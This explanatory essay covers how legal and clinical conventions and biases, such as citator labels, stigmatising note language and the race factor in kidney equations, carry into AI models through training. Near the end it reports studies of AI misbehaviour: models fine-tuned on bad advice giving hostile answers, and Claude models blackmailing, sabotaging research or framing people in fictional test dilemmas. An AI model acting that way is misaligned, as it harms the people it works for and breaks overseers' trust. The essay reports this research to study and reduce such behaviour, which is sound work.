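Sorting and ranking cases involves judgement, so different companies can get different results from the same opinions. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, ran 50 searches in six legal databases, limiting each search to reported cases from one jurisdiction so that the collections were nearly identical. On average, about 40 per cent of the cases in the top ten results appeared in only one database's list, and about 7 per cent appeared in all six. Research assistants judged 67 per cent of Westlaw's results relevant, 57 per cent of Lexis's and roughly 40 per cent for each of the others. The assistants agreed only moderately with one another, so these scores are rough.

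Mart was testing search engines, so the differences mostly reflect engineers' choices, such as which synonyms to add to a search and how close together the words must be. Those choices also change. Mart ran the same search in Fastcase in 2013 and 2016, and all ten top results were different, though only two of the new cases had come out since the first search. The ABA Journal later added a clarification to Mart's *Results May Vary* that the main study's data came from 2015 and that the providers had since changed their algorithms.

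Citators, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite, are better evidence of how editors differ. When a later court discusses a case, the citator's editors choose a label for how the court treated it, such as "overruled" if the case is no longer law, or "distinguished" if the court found that the case didn't apply to the facts before it. The citator turns these labels into coloured signals that lawyers see beside the case.

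Citators even use different conventions for their coloured signals. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compares the signals on the same 1,000 cases. KeyCite left 77.3 per cent of them without a flag, because it only flags negative treatment. Shepard's left 1.3 per cent unmarked, because it also has signals for positive treatment and for cases that later courts have analysed. The two services put a red signal, meaning "no longer good law", on 2.4 and 2.6 per cent of the cases. LexisNexis presents this as near-agreement, but it gives only totals, so the two services could have flagged different cases.

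Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School. He examined 357 instances of one case citing another in which at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite) had reported negative treatment. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53. Hellyer read the opinions himself and judged that Shepard's had missed or mislabelled 33 per cent of the 357, KeyCite 38 per cent and BCite 72 per cent.

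Some of the errors were serious. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for the law journal Jotwell, describes four cases in the sample that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a milder label, and one citator got three of the four wrong. Such mistakes can spread because editors may rely on them when they label other cases.

Hellyer's figures exaggerate how often citators disagree overall, because he left out every citation that all three had treated as harmless. His sample also started from just 73 decisions by a single appeals court in one month of 1984. Some of the disagreement is also legitimate. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) reused his annotations but excluded the citations he had marked as ambiguous, which left 329. They could get the full text for 239 of those, and 46 still had more than one acceptable label. A lawyer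 might reasonably label the same passage "criticism" or "questioning", and the choice would rarely matter.

But Hellyer pointed out, in a passage that Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) quotes, that none of the citators had marked any of the citations as ambiguous. Filevine has a commercial interest in repeating this criticism because it sells a competing citator, but the criticism is fair. A developer that trains on one publisher's labels gets the opinions of that publisher's editors, with no sign of where another editor would have disagreed.

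Attaching a signal to a whole opinion is a convention too, because a court may reject one part of an opinion and leave the rest alone. Filevine's citator instead checks whichever passage the lawyer highlights. But the product manager who led its development conceded to Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checked one passage might not learn that a higher court had reversed the case on another point.

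### What doctors write about patients

Clinical notes have no equivalent of Westlaw's editors. Doctors choose their own words, often in a hurry, and some of those words pass on a judgement of the patient to the next reader. For *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 clinicians and found five kinds of negative language, including disbelief, disapproval and stereotyping. One doctor wrote "He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him." Replacing "claims" with "says" would remove the doubt and keep the medical information.

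Later researchers used software to count such words in much larger collections. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, examined 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a hospital in Chicago. They chose 15 descriptors, such as "refuse", "agitated" and "compliant", and labelled 6,818 sentences by hand to train a model to detect when a doctor used one negatively. The model learned to ignore phrases such as "non-compliant balloon".

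The researchers reported their result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of something between two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After adjusting for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a note containing a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95 per cent confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). The odds were 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as for privately insured patients.

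Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians in another US health system. They looked for language that cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims" or "insists", or on the patient's ability to give an accurate account, such as "poor historian". After adjustment, notes about Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of containing such language compared with notes about white patients, and lower odds of containing praise such as "good historian". Notes about Asian patients had lower odds of doubt and higher odds of praise than notes about white patients.

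The two ratios measure different things, so the smaller one doesn't mean that the second health system was fairer. Sun and colleagues mostly counted words about behaviour, which can differ for reasons that have little to do with the doctor. They acknowledge that a "noncompliant" patient may be unable to afford the treatment or may distrust the hospital. The doctor could then be right about the missed pills and still be blaming the patient for being poor. Differences in behaviour are a weaker explanation for "claims", which describes the doctor's doubt and nothing the patient did. But fewer than 1 per cent of the notes that Beach and colleagues studied contained any of their doubting terms. They call this the tip of an iceberg because doctors can express doubt in subtler ways. That seems plausible, but their software only counted the explicit terms.

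Race may also be a proxy for something else in some of these comparisons. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examined notes about patients with an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and, in the US, mostly affects Black people. These notes had 2.46 times the odds of containing a negative descriptor compared with notes about other Black patients, but about the same odds as notes about people with opioid use disorder. The researchers suggest that the bias may have more to do with the patients' opioid use than with their race. A developer that checked notes only for racial differences could therefore miss a prejudice against people who need strong painkillers.

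Stigmatising language in patient notes can affect treatment. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anna Goddu and colleagues showed clinicians notes about an imaginary patient. Clinicians who read a version with stigmatising language thought worse of the patient and planned less aggressive treatment for the patient's pain.

### Notes written for insurers and lawyers

Doctors also write notes so that they can get paid. Until 2021, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, based its payment for an office visit partly on how much medical history and physical examination the doctor had documented. Record software made it easy to fill in those parts from a template. "Lungs clear" in an old note may therefore mean that a doctor listened to the patient's lungs, or only that nobody changed the template. Hospitals whose payment depends on diagnosis codes also have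 a reason to record every condition that raises it, so the codes, though still useful, are a poor measure of how common each illness is.

Copying adds to the problem. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which clinicians typed only 18 per cent of the text in hospital progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. If one doctor calls a patient "noncompliant", the word can therefore appear in many later notes and look like the independent judgement of several doctors.

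Fear of lawsuits probably also affects the wording. "Refused" was the most common descriptor in the Chicago notes, and doctors have a good reason to record refusals. If a patient turns down a scan and later sues over a missed tumour, the note is evidence that the doctor offered one, though writing "declined" would protect the doctor just as well.

### The race factor in kidney tests

Bias can also enter a record through a formula. To estimate how well a patient's kidneys are filtering, a laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and puts the result into an equation with the patient's age and sex. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. Many US laboratories adopted an equation, published in 2009, that also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

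Suppose the estimate before that last step is 18. It stays at 18 for a white patient, but for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result, it becomes 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9. In the US, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20, so the white patient qualifies, while the Black patient would qualify only after losing more kidney function.

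The researchers included the factor because Black participants in their data had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. But an average across such a broad group can be badly wrong for one person, and here that error could delay a transplant.

In 2021 researchers published a refitted equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. A 50-year-old man who scored 18 before the race factor was applied gets about 19 under the new equation, whatever his race, so he qualifies. However, the new equation tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function slightly and overestimate everyone else's.

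Older records contain the old estimates. A note from 2015 might give a Black patient's result as 21 and add that the patient is not yet eligible for the transplant list, without mentioning that the calculation included race. A developer that has the creatinine level, age and sex can recalculate the estimate. But the record also contains decisions that doctors made because of the old estimate, such as not referring the patient to a transplant centre, and the developer can't correct those in the same way.

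### Which patterns are worth passing on, and who decides?

A convention is worth passing on if it helps the profession do its job. Key Numbers help lawyers find cases, and a label such as "overruled" keeps them from relying on law that is no longer valid, even though editors sometimes choose the wrong label. The extra doubt in Black patients' medical notes doesn't improve anyone's treatment.

Often, though, the same phrase reflects both a convention and a bias. "Poor historian" is a useful warning when a patient is confused, because the next doctor then knows to phone the family. Beach and colleagues found that terms questioning a patient's ability to give an accurate account had 1.50 times the odds of appearing in Black patients' notes, after adjusting for severe mental illness, substance use and the need for an interpreter. A developer that kept every such phrase in its training text would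 keep this unequal use, but deleting them all would also remove the useful warnings. The developer could instead compare how often the phrase appears for similar patients of different races, but it would need data on race and health, which hospitals often remove before sharing notes.

Who can change these patterns depends on the profession. In medicine, the process for changing the kidney equation was fairly public. Two US kidney organisations set up a joint task force, which recommended the 2021 equation, and in 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had held back. In law, Thomson Reuters, a private company, decides what goes under each Key Number without needing approval from any court or bar association. US patients can ask a hospital to amend a note that calls them "noncompliant", but the hospital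 can refuse if it considers the note accurate. A developer that licenses the notes can choose which ones to train on without asking the patients or the doctors who wrote them.

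## How does training carry a profession's conventions into a model?

A model absorbs a profession's conventions mostly through how often they appear in its training data. Pretraining rewards the model for matching its probabilities to how often one wording follows another, so it learns to give a higher probability to phrasing that recurs across thousands of headnotes or clinical notes. Later training can raise or lower that probability, often without the developer having examined it.

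### Why a model copies frequencies

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and Σ adds up the results for all N tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 100 per cent adds nothing to the sum. A token given 50 per cent adds 0.69, and one given 1 per cent adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to it.

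Now suppose the same words come up many times in the corpus. Wording A follows them in a fraction q of cases, and wording B follows in the rest. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss at this point is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q. Any other value of p gives a higher average loss, so training pushes p towards q, the frequency in the text. The formula has no term for whether A is accurate, fair or good practice.

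In an example with invented numbers, a convention appears in 80 per cent of the relevant passages in a licensed corpus and in 30 per cent of those in other text. If the developer gives the two sources equal weight, the convention appears in 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent of the relevant training passages. A model that gives the convention a probability of 55 per cent has an average loss of 0.688, compared with 0.847 if it uses the licensed corpus's 80 per cent and 0.823 if it uses the other text's 30 per cent.

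What users see also depends on how the software turns probabilities into text. If it picks wordings at random in proportion to their probabilities, the convention appears in 55 per cent of answers. If it always picks the most likely wording, the convention appears every time, even though the writers were almost evenly split. In this example the licensed text needs only a little over 40 per cent of the weight to make the convention the most likely wording, so a small change in the mix could change every answer.

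If the licensed text has a recognisable style, a real model can learn to use the convention more often in that style than elsewhere, for example 80 per cent of the time rather than 30. A user who writes like a Westlaw editor may then get answers that follow the editors' conventions more often than a user who writes like a tenant. Models also generalise from similar passages, and may learn a rare convention badly because they have seen few examples.

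### What each stage of training changes

Continued pretraining keeps the same loss and changes the mix of text. Thomson Reuters gave its Thomson model roughly equal amounts of professional documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents and general text. If the rewrites in the example kept the convention at 80 per cent, two-thirds of the training text would have that higher rate, and training would pull the model towards a rate of about 63 per cent.

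Fine-tuning on selected answers usually keeps this loss, so the model moves towards the frequencies of wording in those answers. If the developer has picked only answers in which a patient "declined" treatment, the model will produce "refused" less often, even though the clinical notes it was trained on earlier haven't changed.

Training on scores rewards a model for producing answers that score well, rather than for matching how often a convention appears in its data. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer over another by e raised to the score difference divided by the penalty strength. Suppose the starting model follows the convention 55 per cent of the time, and answers that follow it score higher by twice the penalty strength. The odds rise by a factor of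 about 7.4, so the trained model follows the convention 90 per cent of the time. An equally strong preference against the convention would reduce that to 14 per cent. Graders with a fairly mild preference can therefore make the model strongly favour one side of a question on which the profession was split.

Synthetic data, which one model writes and the same or another model then learns from, can strengthen a pattern. If the first model always picks the likeliest wording, a wording used 55 per cent of the time will be used 100 per cent of the time in the new text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a less extreme version. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times.

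To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions for each biography and scored how much more often it recognised one sex's profession than the other's. The score was 10.32 for the original model and 13.18 after training on human-written biographies. When the model was trained on biographies it had written itself, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one, the score rose to 15.84 after one round and 19.38 after five. The model also got better at predicting its own training text, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen an improvement.

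The gap didn't rise steadily when the model instead wrote biographies from a few examples. It peaked at 18.82 in the second round and had fallen to 13.45 by the fifth, when the model's general abilities were much worse. Thomson Reuters had documents rewritten and kept human-written text in the mix, so its model may behave quite differently from a tiny model trained on its own biographies. But the experiment suggests that a developer should measure bias again after adding synthetic text, even if the loss looks fine.

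### Predicting what doctors did

Some medical models learn from records of care instead of prose. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-record software, runs Cosmos, a collection of records of more than 300 million patients from hospitals and clinics that use Epic. Epic removes details that identify the patients. Cosmos is a closed corpus, since only health systems that contribute records can use its data.

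Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models on 118 million of these patients. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders and the passing of time. The sequences contained 115 billion events in total. The models learned to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. The models started from random weights, so whatever they learned about medicine came from the records and from how the researchers encoded them.

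To make a prediction, a model reads a patient's history and generates dozens of possible futures. If 12 out of 60 include a heart attack, it puts the risk at 20 per cent. Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models the researchers had trained for one task each, though it did worse on some, including predicting heart disease in patients with high cholesterol.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) described a larger successor trained on data from 172 million patients, including children. The researchers measured how often it ranked a patient who had an outcome above one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.799 for predicting whether an adult would be back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.719 for a model built for that task. It scored 0.942 for predicting death within 30 days of a hospital admission.

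A model trained on professional records learns to predict what the records will contain, which isn't always what should happen. The old equation for estimating kidney function kept some Black patients off the transplant waiting list, and those patients' records contain no referral to a transplant centre. Predicting a referral for one of them during training would have increased the model's loss. As its predictions improved, the model would have reproduced the delay more closely.

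Taking race out of the model's inputs would not fix this. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) argues that historically biased data keep their influence even after race is removed. In the kidney example, the missing referral stays in the record even if the model isn't given the patient's race, which it may be able to infer from other details of the history.

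Doctors' mistakes also become training targets. Waxler and colleagues studied patients who were eventually diagnosed with one of nine conditions affecting the joints or immune system. Whatever the diagnosis, their model at some point gave most of the patients at least a 10 per cent risk of osteoarthritis, or wear-and-tear arthritis. The researchers think this is partly because osteoarthritis is common and partly because doctors often record it too early or imprecisely. In another test, the model flagged many liver and pancreas diseases weeks before the diagnosis. But these predictions may have relied on signs that doctors were already testing for the diseases, and the researchers say they can't tell from their analysis whether they did.

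To advise a doctor on a treatment, a model must also estimate the chance of an outcome if the doctor chooses it, but the records supply only the chance among patients whose doctors did choose it. For example, a patient who enters a hospice is more likely to die within a month than one who doesn't, and a good model will predict that. But keeping the patient out wouldn't necessarily prevent the death, because doctors send people to hospices when they are already dying. Nagarathnam and colleagues make the same distinction about their own predictions of what follows a change of medication.

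For some purposes this doesn't matter. A hospital manager who wants to know how many beds will be free on Friday needs to know what doctors will do, including their questionable habits. The newer model's predictions of how long adults would stay in hospital were off by 2.77 days on average, which may well be useful for planning. It becomes a problem if a hospital uses the same prediction to decide how long patients ought to stay.

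A model with good average results can still work less well for some patients. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that Cosmos contains errors of documentation and clinical practice, and that they didn't check performance within particular groups of patients. In the later study, the model was worse at predicting sickle cell crises in children, where it scored between 0.820 and 0.847, than in adults, where it scored 0.915.

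### Tests for race-based medicine

Chatbots can pick up medical conventions even though they learn from far more than medical records. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

All four models gave some race-based answers. Asked how to calculate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, even when the question didn't mention it, and justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question mentioned race. But every model correctly denied that white people have larger brains than Black people. The researchers suggest that human graders may have corrected the most notorious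 falsehoods in training and missed the technical ones. This is plausible because an ordinary grader can recognise a racist claim about brains but may not know how kidney function is calculated.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of the kidney error. They made up 20,000 patients who varied in age, sex, creatinine level and race, and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted the kind of formula laboratories use to each model's answers, which gave a race factor for each model.

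| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's factor is very close to the one in the abandoned equation. GPT-4 had probably absorbed the number from medical text, since a vague prejudice about race would be unlikely to produce such a close match. But its estimates averaged 111.7, while the 2009 equation gave 97.4 for the same patients, so it wasn't simply calculating the old formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied an even larger adjustment than the old equation. If it estimated a white patient's kidney function at 18, it would typically have estimated about 22 for a Black patient with the same results, which is above the threshold for joining the transplant list.

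All three models had presumably seen a great deal of text about kidney function, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly adjusted for race. Something in its training must have made the difference, but outsiders can't tell whether it was newer text, different weighting or later fine-tuning. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so the numbers are better evidence of how a convention can get into a model than of what current chatbots do.

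A 2016 study found that about half of a group of white medical trainees held false beliefs about how Black and white people's bodies differ, and that those trainees judged a Black patient to be in less pain. Early language models seem to have picked up something similar. The Q-Pain audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Those models had little or no fine-tuning to make them behave well, so the results are fairly direct evidence that models can learn such differences from text. Newer tests of pain treatment are more reassuring.

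In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews gave 17 models the 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones. They changed only the patient's race and sex, or a name that suggested them, and compared each answer with the answer for a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel of models showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. In every comparison of pain ratings, the two ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale.

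The result is weaker for opioids. In their first study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids, large enough to matter a great deal to patients. They also used only one prompt format, and no clinician reviewed the six new cases. The models differed from one another far more than they discriminated. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of answers under one setup and 93 per cent under another.

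Fine-tuning may have removed the bias that GPT-3 learned, but the newer models also differ from GPT-3 in size, data and almost everything else. Other tests still show problems. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3 per cent of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Some of those changes could be noise, because models often give different answers to the same question.

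### Models trained on clinical notes

A model trained on a hospital's notes should be a better place to look for the hospital's habits. Soetan (2026) examined ClinicalBERT in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. Other researchers made ClinicalBERT in 2019 by training Google's BERT model further on notes from a Boston hospital. BERT learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The notes come from a research database, so Soetan could compare the model with the text it was trained on.

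Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted different races and sexes, and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused" and "agreed". If a model simply copies word frequencies, its differences between groups should match those in the notes. Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in white patients' notes, yet the model assigned the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

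Soetan's conclusion that most of the bias comes from the model and not from its training data seems premature. Soetan calculated word frequencies by race using the hospital's admission tables, but ClinicalBERT was trained on the notes, not those tables. It could learn from the notes to connect "refused" with Black patients only where a note mentioned the patient's race, and many notes don't. The model had also learned about race from general text before it was trained on the notes. The statistics are a little uncertain too, because the paper reports 32 significant findings in one place and 17 in another.

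Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a word's frequency in the files will reappear in the model's output. A developer who found that "refused" was twice as common in Black patients' notes might expect the model to overuse it for them, but in this case would have been wrong about the direction.

Other researchers have compared clinical models with general ones. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, tested eight models on three sets of medical questions and found that medical fine-tuning didn't necessarily make a model less biased. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) reported that clinically fine-tuned models showed the most widespread biases in almost every task. The models may have absorbed medicine's prejudices from medical text, but fine-tuning may also have weakened the effects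 of the general model's earlier training against bias. Comparing finished models can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can put such a bias into a model on purpose. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a team trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively or to give Asian patients lower doses. They trained only on final answers, not on the model's reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can learn these biases from examples of decisions, without any text that argues for them. It doesn't show how strong a pattern in ordinary hospital records would have to be to have the same effect.

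### Do models judge like judges?

A judge's published opinion is also an imperfect record of how the judge reached a decision. Judges explain their rulings by citing precedent, and rarely write that they felt sorry for somebody. A model trained on opinions might learn how judges justify their decisions without learning what influenced those decisions.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges responded to sympathy but not noticeably to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, even when prompted to behave more like a human judge. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides only by applying legal rules.

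Some people might want judges to be formalist. A model would also learn formalism if it learned from the reasons judges give in their opinions, but the experiment can't show that opinions were the cause. OpenAI's fine-tuning could have taught GPT-4o to be careful and follow rules in general, and one simulated case is weak evidence of how models judge.

### Can training in one field change behaviour in another?

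Habits a model learns in one field can also spread to others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on bad medical advice, then asked them unrelated questions on topics such as power and relations between the sexes. Some of the models gave harmful or hostile answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

One explanation is that the model learns what kind of person would write the answers, as well as the answers themselves. A writer who keeps giving dangerous medical advice is probably careless or malicious, and the easiest way for the model to predict such text may be to imitate that kind of writer on every subject. A professional corpus might have a milder effect of the same kind and teach a model to sound cautious or deferential outside the profession's field. But the experiment's training sets contained only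 bad advice, whereas a real medical corpus is mostly sound, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far ordinary professional habits would spread to other subjects.

Anthropic has tested how to train a model so that its good behaviour carries over to new situations (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of tests. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved properly, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

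The researchers then rewrote the training answers so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent. In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma instead of the AI, and Claude gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, because the rate went back up to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the final rewriting of the answers.

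The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these texts resembled the tests, yet in one experiment training on them cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Models given different documents about their intended values ended up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

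If this carries over to professional text, it matters which parts of a corpus a developer licenses. Settled cases show what lawyers did, while treatises and ethics opinions also explain why. A model trained on the explanations might handle unfamiliar cases better and interpret its graders' examples differently than a model trained only on the cases. However, none of these experiments used a professional corpus, and Anthropic's documents described how the model itself should behave, which a legal treatise doesn't.

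There is also good evidence that trained character does not extend far beyond the situations used in training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases like their tests, its scores on separate behaviour audits did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier Claude models had learned to behave well almost entirely in conversations, and that training didn't carry over well to work with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name.

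Training can spread a disposition widely or leave it confined to one setting. The Anthropic results suggest that explanations and varied examples help it spread, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why. A domain model that follows a convention when a lawyer asks for a memo may not follow it when filling in a form, so a developer would have to test both.

### The experiment that would settle more

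None of the studies above trains one base model with and without a named professional corpus and then tests both versions for that profession's conventions. Proskurina and colleagues come closest, because they measured the same model before and after training it on human-written biographies. But those biographies describe professionals and don't record how any profession does its work. Doll and colleagues trained models on German medical text, but they measured performance and style and did not look for medical conventions.

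A better experiment would train three copies of one base model on different text. The first would get court opinions with Westlaw's headnotes and Key Numbers, the second would get the same opinions without the editors' additions, and the third would get general text. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of tokens and the later fine-tuning. If the first copy sorted new cases as Westlaw's editors do and the second didn't, the headnotes would almost certainly be the cause. The researchers would need to repeat each run a few times, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance.

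They could also vary how much the licensed text counts. Using the illustrative convention from earlier, which appears in 80 per cent of licensed text and 30 per cent of other text, the simple frequency theory makes these predictions:

| Weight of licensed text | Predicted probability of the convention | If the software always picks the likeliest wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | never appears |
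| 25% | 42.5% | never appears |
| 50% | 55% | always appears |
| 75% | 67.5% | always appears |
| 100% | 80% | always appears |

If the real probabilities rose more steeply than this, the model would be amplifying the convention. If they hardly moved, the convention would come from somewhere else. Testing each copy before and after fine-tuning would show whether graders had removed a convention or only made it less visible.

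To study bias, the researchers could edit clinical notes so that doubting words such as "claims" are equally common for Black and white patients with similar conditions. They could then train one copy of a model on the original notes and another on the edited ones. Any difference between the models would come from the doubting words, since the medical facts would be the same.

Approved researchers could run a small version of this experiment today with the Boston notes behind ClinicalBERT, though a small model might not behave like a large one. For Westlaw or Cosmos, they would need the data holder's help. Thomson Reuters could probably afford the experiment, given how little its final training run cost, but it sells its editors' judgement as an advantage and might not want to publish a measurement of how much that judgement slants the answers.

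## Whose experts decide what a good answer is?

After pretraining, developers often pay professionals to teach a model what a good answer looks like. The professionals may write answers for the model to imitate, choose the better of two answers, or write rubrics for scoring answers. A model can learn a professional convention this way even if the convention appears nowhere in the licensed text.

### From a physician's criterion to a changed model

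HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of them from situations that physicians had listed. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties then wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. The criteria cover accuracy and completeness, as well as matters such as clear communication and asking for missing information. Several physicians also validated 34 shared criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to an emergency department.

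OpenAI designed HealthBench to measure models, but a developer can also train on its rubrics. Suppose a parent asks about a feverish toddler. A physician decides that the answer should list the symptoms that need urgent care (weight 1.0), ask the child's exact age (0.7) and acknowledge the parent's worry (0.3). A second model, called the judge, checks the answer against each criterion. An answer that meets the first and third gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

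*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scores of this kind to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. An algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The criterion is not in the model's prompt, but if answers that ask the child's age keep scoring higher, the model will ask more often, perhaps even in conversations for which no physician wrote criteria.

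In one experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Here the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score out of ten instead of adding up its weights.

| How the model learned | Score on the unseen questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
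| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on physicians' rubrics worked much better than imitating expert answers, though the test also used physicians' rubrics, which gave it an advantage. Training on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked just as well, but without reference answers the score was only 32.0 per cent. Professional judgement can therefore enter through a reference answer even if no professional wrote the criteria.

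OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and that their feedback becomes rubrics. The company describes these as a way to measure answers and says the physicians' work improves ChatGPT. It doesn't say that the rubrics supply training scores directly, so the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues is better evidence of how a criterion can change a model.

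### What rubrics reward

Medical rubrics mostly repeat published guidelines. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 tasks for clinicians that 190 physicians contributed to. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the test's grading criteria with published guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. The 28 could be mistakes, or cases where experienced doctors had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

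Agreement with guidelines is reassuring if the guidelines are right. But a 2015 rubric that followed standard practice might well have rewarded adjusting kidney test results for race, and training a model on it would have reinforced that error.

Rubrics can also demand more than professionals usually do. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Other physicians, from leading hospitals, then answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The cases were hard, because the researchers had removed those on which AI models scored above 50 per cent. Even so, a model trained on these criteria would learn the profession's idea of a thorough answer, which is quite different from how physicians normally answer.

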